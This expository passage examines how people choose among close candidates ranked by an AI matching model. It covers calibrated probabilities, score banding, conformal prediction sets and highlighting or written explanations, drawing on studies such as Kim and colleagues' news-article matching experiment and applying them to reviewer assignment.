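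The examiners had passed over three higher-ranked candidates before settling on Mayfield, so they weren't simply accepting the top one. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Justice Department's inspector general blamed the unusual similarity between Mayfield's print and the blurry print they were trying to identify. Once the examiners had found some matching features, they began to see others in the blurry print that were only in Mayfield's. The search led to the error even if its ranking didn't influence the examiners, because it found someone whose prints were similar enough to fool experts.

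### When following is worth it

Checking takes time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the extra accuracy. Kim and colleagues' bonus, which shrank as people took longer, makes it possible to calculate when reading paid. Take the base pay for one question, about 20 cents, as one unit. Someone who instantly picked the top-ranked article on a hard question earned an average bonus of 0.333 × 0.5 = 0.167 units. To earn more by reading, a participant needed the following accuracy:

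| Time taken | Bonus if right | Accuracy needed to beat an instant pick |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 0.5 | 33% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 0.4 | 42% |
| 60 to 90 seconds | 0.3 | 56% |
| 90 to 120 seconds | 0.2 | 83% |
| Over 120 seconds | 0 | Impossible |

Reading earned the control group slightly more money on the hard questions but lost them money on the easy ones, where an instant pick earned the full 0.5.

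Over the whole test, a participant who always followed the model and answered instantly would have earned 4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.167 = 4.0 units. Someone who spent 30 to 60 seconds on every question, with perfect accuracy on the easy ones and the control group's accuracy on the hard ones, would have earned about 3.8. The best approach was to follow the scores on the easy questions and do the reading on the hard ones, which would have earned about 4.2. The best and worst of these approaches differ by only about 8 cents, so it was not foolish to follow the model throughout.

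Rewards for accuracy seem to change how people use advice. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to an AI whose advice was usually wrong almost stopped people from saying that they didn't know. Without a reward for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without the AI. When they were paid for accuracy, they asked for advice less, gave more right answers and said "I don't know" somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without the AI.

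Reading takes an editor's time, and a bad match gives the journal a poor review. Suppose that spending 20 minutes on the candidates' publications raises the chance of choosing the best reviewer from 98% to 99% when one candidate leads by a wide margin, and from 45% to 60% when the scores are close. The gain is then 15 times as large in the close case. The passport officers' results suggest that the gain in close cases could be much smaller than this, since people may read carefully and still be unable to tell the candidates apart.

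## Showing users that the candidates are nearly tied

An editor who saves careful reading for the close cases needs to know which cases are close, and a score gap of 0.01 doesn't show that by itself. A display could convert the scores to probabilities, group candidates that are too close to separate, or list more candidates when the model's uncertainty is high.

### Turning scores into probabilities

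With calibrated probabilities, the editor might see "A 52%, B 42%, C 6%" instead of the scores 0.97, 0.96 and 0.86. These percentages assume the same invented noise level as the Yarmouk example. Calibrated means that, for example, about 52% of the candidates marked 52% turn out to be right.

Converting a score gap into a percentage requires past cases with known answers. The simplest method is to group past lists by score gap and count how often the top-ranked candidate was right. If it was right in 45 of 100 past lists with a gap below 0.02, the display shows 45% for the next such list. Even with 100 cases, that figure could be off by about 10 percentage points.

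Fitting a formula takes fewer cases. The earlier formula for turning scores into probabilities has one unknown number, δ/σ², and software can search for the value that makes the recorded right answers most probable. Temperature scaling, a common method for image classifiers and language models, similarly fits one number, T. It divides the model's raw outputs by T before converting them to probabilities, and a T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together.

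*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that scaling can correct a model's average confidence and still leave confidence a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In 554 decisions on an image task, the language model GPT-4.1 averaged 97% confidence but was right only 53% of the time. Scaling with a T of 16.5 lowered the average confidence to 53%. But a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 64% of the time before scaling and 62% after, compared with 50% by chance.

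A matching model could have the same fault. In the earlier example of 100 papers, a display that showed the model's overall accuracy of 86% for every paper would be calibrated on average, but it wouldn't show users which 20 cases were close.

Peer review also has few cases where the correct answer is known. Face and fingerprint searches are easier to calibrate because testers can use images from people whose identities are known.

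### When the stated confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph came from. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

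| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the confidence shown was 10 points too low or too high, people lost about 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of those shown the low figure recognised that it was too low, and 26% of those shown the high figure recognised that it was too high.

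In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters then recognised that its confidence was off. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and began rejecting good suggestions, and their final results were no better.

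Li and Steyvers (2026) report more hopeful results in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants saw an AI's confidence score, judged whether the AI was right, and learned the answer immediately. Over 50 rounds, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. People had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never learned to do much better than chance.

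These were unusually good conditions for learning. Someone who knew the rule could have been right 97% of the time from the confidence score alone, and participants had no other information to use. An editor has a much weaker signal and hardly any feedback. Li and Steyvers also estimate that people initially treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%, so a new user may not take a warning of "45%" seriously enough.

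Results are mixed on whether people use displayed confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Gor and colleagues found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict when trivia players switched to the AI's answer.

### Correct probabilities and the user's own judgement

People can find it hard to combine even perfectly calibrated confidence with what they already think. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this on 703 people with a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess.

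The AI's probabilities were correct on average, but piles with the same probability differed in how many red cards they held. For one group of players, the researchers biased the 21 visible cards so that redder piles looked less red and blacker piles looked less black. Among piles with the same AI probability, these players could therefore feel surer of red when red was less likely. An editor would be in a similar position if they felt surest about famous reviewers, and the famous ones tended to be a poorer fit than others with the same model score.

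Players whose first guess was the worse colour ended up with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the other groups. Recalibrating the AI separately for different levels of the players' own confidence recovered only about 2 points. The researchers created the conflict by choosing which cards to show, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such conflicts are in real work.

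*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence that an AI displays. An editor who knows a field well could therefore become unsure just from seeing many lists of candidates marked as nearly tied.

Seeing cautious probabilities from an AI can improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and were then tested without it. One group saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100% because the AI was so accurate. Another saw more cautious probabilities from the same AI, and a third saw only its verdicts. Most participants were overconfident to begin with. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, cutting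 its calibration error by about a third, though its accuracy improved no more than the other groups'.

This doesn't mean a display should understate the AI's confidence while people are using it. The experiment took the AI away and then measured what people had learned. In Li and colleagues' study, people were still using the AI, and those with an underconfident one gained the least from it.

### Treating close scores as ties

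Employers have the same problem with test scores. If an employer hires strictly by score, an applicant with 90 beats one with 89, although a second test might reverse their order. Score banding treats applicants as tied if their scores differ by no more than measurement error could explain. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998) trace banding to a 1991 paper by Cascio and three colleagues, who wanted to keep the benefit of testing while screening out fewer members of protected groups.

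The calculation starts with the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between a person's score and their true score:

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently the test measures people. Harvill's *Standard Error of Measurement*, a teaching module, uses an example with an SEM of 3. A comparison of two applicants involves two errors, so the standard error of the difference (SED) is larger by the same √2 as in the noise model:

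SED = SEM × √2 = 3 × 1.41 ≈ 4.24

The scores of two equally good applicants will differ by chance by no more than about 8.3 points (1.96 × 4.24) in 95% of comparisons. If the best score is 90, the band of tied scores therefore reaches down to 81.7. Applicants with 90, 88 and 83 count as tied, and one with 81 falls outside the band. The employer then chooses within the band by other means, such as experience, seniority or a random draw.

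The psychologist Frank Schmidt objected in 1991 that such procedures are "fatally flawed logically". In the example, scores of 90 and 83 count as tied despite the 7-point gap, while scores of 83 and 81 count as different despite being only 2 points apart. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that this is inconsistent but denies that it is fatal, since many other ways of measuring people and making decisions share the flaw. A pass mark, for instance, also separates two nearly identical candidates.

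Much of the dispute is about the purpose of banding. According to a summary of the debate in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, supporters argue that banding reduces the harm to minority applicants with little loss in performance. Murphy, one of the neutral commentators, thought it would probably be better to openly make diversity a hiring criterion.

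Banding also faces technical objections. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* shows that a band can be wider than the standard deviation of the scores and include a large share of the applicants. By the formulas above, a band is wider than the standard deviation whenever reliability is below about 0.87. Scherbaum (2018) points out that a band is only as accurate as the reliability estimate used to calculate it. Bowler, Gasperson and colleagues (2013) argue that the usual formula is the wrong one to use, because the SEM describes how observed scores scatter around a true score, while an employer has the observed scores and wants to know the true ones.

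A matching display could use the same method, with the noise σ in place of the SEM. An editor would see "A, B and C: too close to separate", perhaps with the names in alphabetical order. This would stop a lead of 0.01 from looking decisive, though one name would still have to be listed first.

With a σ of 0.05, the band would be about 0.14 wide and would include all three reviewers, even C at 0.86. But C has only a 6% chance of being the best, given the values used for the percentages above. The band is wide because it includes everyone whose lower score could be due to chance, which is a much weaker condition than being equally good. An editor who treated the three as tied and picked one at random would choose C a third of the time.

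### Lists that grow with doubt

A prediction set is a candidate list whose length depends on the case. The user might see one name when the model is sure and five when it isn't, with a statement such as "there is a 90% probability that the answer is one of these". Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the length so that the statement holds. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
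2. Score each case by how badly the model did on the right answer. The usual score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. With n past cases, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, calculate the same score for every candidate and keep those at or below the threshold.

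With 99 past cases and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every candidate with a probability of at least 20%. Reviewers A (52%) and B (42%) stay on the list, and C (6%) drops out. All three Yarmouk articles (45%, 30% and 25%) stay.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore falls in the first 90 positions 90% of the time, and in those cases the right answer is in the set. This holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a bad model produces large sets.

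The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α for a new case drawn in the same way as the past ones. This probability is an average over all the cases that might arise and all the collections of past cases that might have set the threshold. With only 99 past cases, a particular threshold could easily produce sets that contain the right answer 85% or 95% of the time.

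A candidate set can meet its coverage guarantee on average and still often omit the right candidate when the scores are close. Suppose a fifth of cases are close, and the set contains the right candidate in 54% of those and 99% of the clear ones. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that coverage may fall short for some groups, such as cases with large sets.

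A journal could set a separate threshold for lists with a small score gap, using only past lists of that kind. The guarantee would then apply to close cases as a group, but still not to any single case. This approach would require many more past cases with known answers, and the lists would probably be longer.

### What happened when people used prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the three-answer lists and the prediction sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often, and didn't show the model's scores or ranking.

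Prediction sets beat the fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with a fixed list of three answers. The benefit was greatest when the set had only one answer, which happened in the cases that were easiest for the model. The model's top-ranked answer in the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time, so someone who always chose it would have beaten the average participant in every group.

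Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a different pattern. Their 600 participants chose among 1,000 labels for each image. Some images were ordinary and others were heavily distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow. The researchers classified images as easy or hard by how much probability the model gave the right label.

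| Images (average size of the prediction set) | Top label only | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard (8) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy (5 or 28) | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard (30) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard (91) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Here the prediction sets did best on hard images and worst on easy distorted ones. On ordinary hard images, where the sets were even larger and averaged about 52 labels, accuracy with a prediction set was only 52.8%.

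The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues' prediction sets averaged fewer than three answers and often had just one, whereas half of the easy distorted images in Zhang and colleagues' study came with about 28 labels. Zhang and colleagues' fixed lists also showed the model's confidence in each label, and the prediction sets didn't. On easy images, a list of ten with one label at 95% is much quicker to use than a list of 28 without confidence scores.

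People may have done better with prediction sets on hard distorted images because the sets contained the right label more often, not because a long list made them more careful. The sets contained the right label for 90% of those images, while the top ten contained it for 60% in one group and 20% in the other. In the last row of the table, people who saw no predictions scored 52.2%, as well as people did with a set of 91 labels.

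Participants in both studies could ignore the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people should have that option. Their 2,751 participants sorted 1,200 noisy images into 16 categories. Alone, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time. Some participants had to choose from the model's list, called a prediction set, while others could also pick "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on it.

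People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could go outside it, at every reasonable setting of the error rate. People often seem to misjudge when to leave the set. They were nearly always right on the easiest images, whatever the size of the set, but on harder ones they did better with smaller sets, provided the right answer was included.

Requiring people to choose from a list also leads some of them to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to keep the rate of these mistakes below a chosen limit, and finds that a stricter limit lowers accuracy. The requirement seems a bad fit for reviewer assignment, where the editor often knows things that the model doesn't.

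*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't settle how a person should best use a prediction set. A set of three reviewers looks the same whether their chances are 45%, 30% and 25% or 60%, 20% and 20%. An editor with a mild reason to prefer the second reviewer should act on it in the first case but probably not in the second, and would need the probabilities to tell the two cases apart.

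### Probabilities for every answer

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) is an early medical study comparing ways to display a model's predictions. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people, mostly doctors, to diagnose images of skin lesions, first alone and then with help from a neural network. One display gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, another combined these into a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses.

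Doctors with good AI support made more accurate diagnoses than either doctors or the AI alone, and the least experienced doctors gained the most. The form of the support also matters, according to the university's announcement, carried by Medical Xpress (2020). But the study can't isolate the value of showing uncertainty. A doctor who sees all seven probabilities learns both which diagnosis is most likely and how close the others are, and none of the displays named only the most likely diagnosis.

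Later research has mostly measured the effect of AI help in general. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies and found that only this one had compared forms of display. From a pooled analysis of ten, it estimates that AI help raised the share of cancers that clinicians caught from 74.8% to 81.1%, and the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared from 81.5% to 86.1%.

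### Knowing when to look harder

These displays can show people that a case is close, but not which candidate is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when people using prediction sets mislabelled ordinary images, the right label was in the set they were shown 60% of the time.

The cases that a display marks as doubtful also tend to be hard for people. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, participants who had no help were less accurate on the items for which the model would have produced a long prediction set. A warning therefore leads people to put the most effort into the items they are most likely to get wrong.

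For the Calbuco question, an accurate display might give each of the three articles about 33%. A reader would then know not to stop at the first plausible article, but would still have to find the rivers.

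## Which added information helps people choose between close candidates

Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of highlighting that might help a reader find the deciding detail, such as the rivers in the Calbuco question.

### Four ways to highlight an article

SHAP is a popular method for explaining a model's output, in this case the affinity score. It coloured words cyan if they raised an article's score and pink if they lowered it, with darker shades for larger effects.

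To measure a word's effect, SHAP compares the score with and without that word. The effect can depend on which other words are present, so SHAP averages over the different orders in which the words could be added. Suppose only two words in an article matter, and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "Volcano" only | 0.70 |
| "Rivers" only | 0.54 |
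| Both | 0.72 |

Adding "volcano" raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.18 if it comes after "rivers", an average of 0.19. For "rivers" the average is 0.03. The two effects add up to 0.22, which is the whole difference between the first and last rows. "Volcano" therefore gets a dark shade and "rivers" a pale one. (A real article has far too many combinations to try them all, so the software approximates.)

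BERTSum, a summarization model, picked the three most important sentences in each article and marked them in a single colour to save people reading time. Its input doesn't include the query, so it would mark the same three sentences for any query.

Kim and colleagues designed the other two methods, Co-occurrence and Semantic, for this task. For each summary sentence, both methods find the three most similar sentences in each article. Every summary sentence has its own colour, so a reader can see which parts of an article match it. Closer matches get darker shades, and phrases that match exactly get the darkest.

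Co-occurrence measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, even if other words come in between. If the sequence has L words and the sentences have m and n words, the similarity is:

2L / (m + n)

The sentence about rivers in the Calbuco summary has 17 words, and its counterpart in the correct article has 21. Their longest shared sequence is "residents evacuated as a", so the similarity is 8/38, or 0.21. Both sentences also contain "river levels" and "volcanic flows", but these phrases don't raise the similarity because the article puts them after the evacuation and the summary puts them before it.

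Semantic uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector, and compares the vectors by cosine similarity. This lets it match sentences that mean the same thing but use different words or a different order.

### Two methods that helped and two that hurt

| Highlighting | Accuracy on hard questions | p-value against control | Time per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 46.6% | | 41.7 seconds |
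| SHAP | 35.2% | 0.0016 | Shorter than control |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 0.0056 | 48.9 seconds |
| Co-occurrence | Higher than control | 0.0030 | Shorter than control |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 0.0030 | 32.9 seconds |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the highlighting had no effect. Running four tests makes a false alarm more likely, so Kim and colleagues used a correction that lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.013. All four p-values are below the lower threshold.

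Semantic had the highest accuracy. The accuracy for Co-occurrence appears only as a bar in a chart, but the two methods have the same p-value, so Co-occurrence was probably only slightly less accurate.

The Semantic group got about 7 of the 12 hard questions right, compared with 5.6 in the control group. If people either find the deciding detail or guess, as assumed earlier, the Semantic group found it on about 38% of the questions, nearly twice the control group's 20%. By the same estimate, the SHAP group found it on only about 3%, and it did hardly better than someone who always picks the top-ranked candidate.

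Semantic's users were also about 20% faster than the control group, so their higher accuracy didn't come from reading longer. BERTSum's users were slower and less accurate.

No method clearly improved accuracy on the easy questions, where every group scored slightly below the model's 100% and had almost no room to improve. Semantic saved time, with an average of 26.6 seconds per easy question compared with 34.4 in the control group.

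### Why SHAP and BERTSum missed the rivers

In the correct Calbuco article, both Co-occurrence and Semantic clearly highlighted the sentence about the rivers. SHAP and BERTSum did not.

BERTSum understandably left out the rivers, since a good three-sentence summary of an article about an eruption could omit them. The detail matters only because the query mentions it and the other two articles don't.

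SHAP takes the query into account, but it explains each article's score separately. If a word like "Calbuco" raises all three scores by about the same amount, it gets a dark shade in every article and doesn't help distinguish them. Someone choosing between close candidates needs to see how they differ, but SHAP mostly shows what they have in common with the query.

This is worse when the top-ranked article is wrong, as it was on two-thirds of the hard questions. Kim and colleagues point out that the explanation then works more like a "justification" of the model's mistake. The second wrong Calbuco article reports two eruptions in 24 hours and a red alert for the right two towns. Highlighting those facts accurately explains the high score, but it also gives people a good reason to choose the wrong article.

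SHAP also adds no new evidence, because it describes the same model that produced the score. Semantic uses a different language model and compares single sentences instead of whole articles, so it can pick up a detail that barely affects the affinity score.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to SHAP, which coloured individual words, while the two successful methods worked with sentences. Kim and colleagues considered applying SHAP to one summary sentence at a time, but decided that people wouldn't normally use it that way. They also left its output unfiltered. Its users were the most likely to say there were too many highlights, so a version with fewer highlights might have done less harm.

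### Highlights that people liked

At the end of the experiment, most people in each of the four groups that saw highlights said the highlights had helped. Most of the BERTSum group said the highlights were the most helpful information they had, though that group was 10 percentage points less accurate than people who saw no highlights. The SHAP group was more divided about what had helped most.

People had little way of knowing whether the highlighting helped, because each person saw only one kind and never tried the hard questions without it. A highlighted sentence that matches the summary also feels like progress, even if the other articles contain the same fact.

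Cohen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a study of 27 students solving visual puzzles. After seeing the AI's answer, the students saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI, and could then change their own answer again.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
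| After seeing the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made the students more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. So a journal that tests a new display by asking its editors whether they like it could easily adopt one that makes their choices worse.

### Hard to solve or hard to decide

Other research has produced conflicting results on whether explanations help with hard cases. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and say whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that most influenced its suggestion, much as SHAP does.

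The researchers were interested in 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most common answer, the difficulty is:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The value d is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 84% choose the same profession, d is 0.2.

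On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't. The advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong suggestions. This change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the corresponding pattern in people's accuracy was not (p = 0.118). With just 14 biographies, the result is only suggestive. It also doesn't show how the highlights affected people's choices when the AI was right.

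Vasconcelos et al. found the opposite pattern with mazes. When the AI drew its suggested path, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 × 50), but the drawing made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes. A wrong path always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

A large maze is difficult because it takes a long time to solve, but it has one right answer, and a drawn path makes checking quick. A biography is difficult when it fits more than one profession, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting the word "hospital" doesn't settle whether someone is a physician or a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people have nothing to check the AI against in such cases, because they don't know the answer themselves.

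In further experiments, Vasconcelos et al. kept the mazes the same but changed how hard it was to check the AI's path. When the AI wrote out its path as a list of turns ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, they accepted none, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, as one would expect if they weighed the effort of checking against the reward.

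### What a person can check

Fok and Weld (2023) develop this into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

Their evidence is a table of 29 experimental results. They looked for cases in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone.

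| Explanation allows verification? | Results | Did people with the AI beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, but the AI's answer and confidence were enough without the explanation |

This support is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known. They may have counted some explanations as verifiable because those explanations worked. Classifying the explanations before running the experiments would be a stronger test.

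The theory does explain why similar-looking highlights can have opposite effects. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to answer where Einstein was born. But a few highlighted words of praise don't show that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, Semantic's highlights let a reader check whether an article mentions the rivers, while SHAP's show only which words affected the model's score.

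Fok and Weld also describe a variation on the maze that closely resembles choosing from a candidate list, in which a person must find which of three exits has the shortest path. They predict that drawing only the path to the recommended exit won't help, because the person would still have to work out the other two. Drawing the shortest paths to all three should help, they predict, but they did not test this. An editor who sees only a paragraph praising reviewer A is like the person shown one path, because even a true paragraph doesn't show that reviewer B is worse.

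Added information may also let people confirm an answer but not rule it out. A path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. Similarly, a highlighted sentence about rivers confirms that an article mentions them, but if no such sentence is highlighted, the software may have missed one. Semantic always highlights its three best matches for each summary sentence, however poor they are. If all three are pale and irrelevant, the reader has good reason to suspect that the article lacks the detail. This check is much quicker than reading the whole article but less certain.

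Close candidates can be difficult in either way. The Calbuco question is like a maze, because one fact settles it, but that fact is hard to find. Choosing between two reviewers who both know a paper's subject well may be more like the biographies. Their publications may contain no single sentence that decides between them, and better highlighting can't supply one.

### Hotel rooms and classified documents

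An experiment with photographs comes closer to an ordinary candidate list. TraffickCam is a search engine that helps anti-trafficking analysts identify hotel rooms. It takes a photograph and returns others ranked by similarity. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave some participants heatmaps showing which parts of two photographs made the software rate them as similar.

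Each participant searched for two easy hotels and two hard ones and submitted a ranked list. A list scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second, and 0 if it was missing. On the hard searches, the average was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with heatmaps weren't significantly faster or more confident either.

The analysis included only 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers also excluded seven people who had access to the heatmaps but never opened one, and those who opened them may have been more careful to begin with.

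One of the paper's examples has the same problem as SHAP's highlights. The heatmap marks the decorative scarves on the beds in two different hotels as the main similarity. A closer look shows that the scarves' stripes differ, and so do the lamps, which the heatmap doesn't mark. Some participants who understood how image search works used the heatmaps only to confirm what they had already noticed, which is probably the safest way to use them.

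Added information can also mislead experts. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) asked 14 specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to decide whether short excerpts contained classified information. When software wrongly labelled a classified excerpt as unclassified and gave a list of key terms, highlights and a score, the experts were 25% less accurate than when they had no suggestion. A wrong label alone caused no significant drop in accuracy.

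That comparison is flawed because the bare labels supposedly came from a different kind of software, which the experts may have treated differently. In a second experiment, seven experts read full documents and could click through the official classification rules. Wrong suggestions didn't clearly lower their accuracy. This fits the idea that people resist bad advice when they can check it, but with seven people the margin of error was very large.

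### Written explanations from language models

A language model can explain its choice in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than coloured words. Cohen and colleagues tested this with their law school logic questions, which ChatGPT-5 answered. One of four groups of 20 students saw only those answers.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
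|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with it much more often when it was right, and were the only group to beat its own accuracy of 60%. More surprisingly, they also corrected more of its mistakes. Each group faced 80 wrong answers in total, and they corrected 38 of them, compared with 22 in the group that saw no explanation. (The paper reports exactly the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy. One of them is probably a copying error, so it isn't clear how strong the evidence on corrections is.)

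A likely reason is that a student can compare a written argument with the text of the question and notice where it goes wrong. This appears to conflict with Fok and Weld's claim that written explanations of logic questions don't allow verification. They based that claim on an earlier experiment, which also supplied Cohen and colleagues' expert explanations. A clearer explanation of the same question may be easier to verify, in which case the quality of the writing matters as well as the type of task.

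Written explanations did worse than option probabilities in a study of 100 students solving visual puzzles. Students who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the probability of each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant, but they would matter a lot if they were real. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. If it had been right on only a third, like the matching model on the hard questions, and the students had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 39% with written explanations and 50% with probabilities.

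An explanation is more useful to an editor if it makes a specific claim that the editor can check in a minute, such as "Reviewer A has published two papers on hashing for document search." A vague explanation like "Reviewer A's broad expertise makes them an excellent fit" gives the editor nothing to check and could make a wrong candidate more persuasive.

### Why this one and not that one

Most explanations give the reasons for one choice. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another, and leaves out what the two have in common. For the Calbuco articles, it would mention the rivers but not the eruptions, the ash, the alert or the exclusion zone.

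In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 628 people who had to recommend exercises. One model chose the best option, and a second predicted what a typical person would choose. The software then identified how the two choices differed, and a language model explained the differences in writing.

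People who saw explanations comparing the AI's choice with the one they were likely to favour became better at making the decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary, one-sided explanations. The two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to teach people less, but this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers measured learning over a short period and don't know whether it lasts.

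The experiment supports using contrastive explanations to teach people, but it doesn't show that they improve the choice at hand. They do suit a candidate list unusually well. Buçinca and colleagues had to build a model to predict which alternative a person had in mind, but when an editor sees two reviewers with close scores, the alternative is already listed second.

To help an editor choose between candidates with close scores, an explanation would have to compare the candidates themselves and not their scores. The gap between the scores may be mostly noise, and the editor could easily mistake an explanation of it for a reason to prefer the top-ranked candidate.

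### The case for and against adding information

Semantic's result is the best argument for adding information. Semantic raised accuracy on hard questions by 12 percentage points and saved almost 9 seconds a question, whereas most ways of making people more careful slow them down.

Sceptics can reply that the test suited the method. Kim and colleagues added a detail found in only one article to many of the summaries, then measured how well people did with software that looks up each sentence of the summary. Nobody adds such a detail to a paper that needs a reviewer.

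The trial version of their tool for peer review pairs sentences from a submission's abstract with similar ones from a reviewer's past abstracts, as Semantic does for news. Some of the pairs were introductory sentences, which showed little more than that the reviewer worked in the right general area. The colleagues who tried the tool found the titles of the reviewer's most relevant papers particularly useful. Titles are also quick to read and easy to check.

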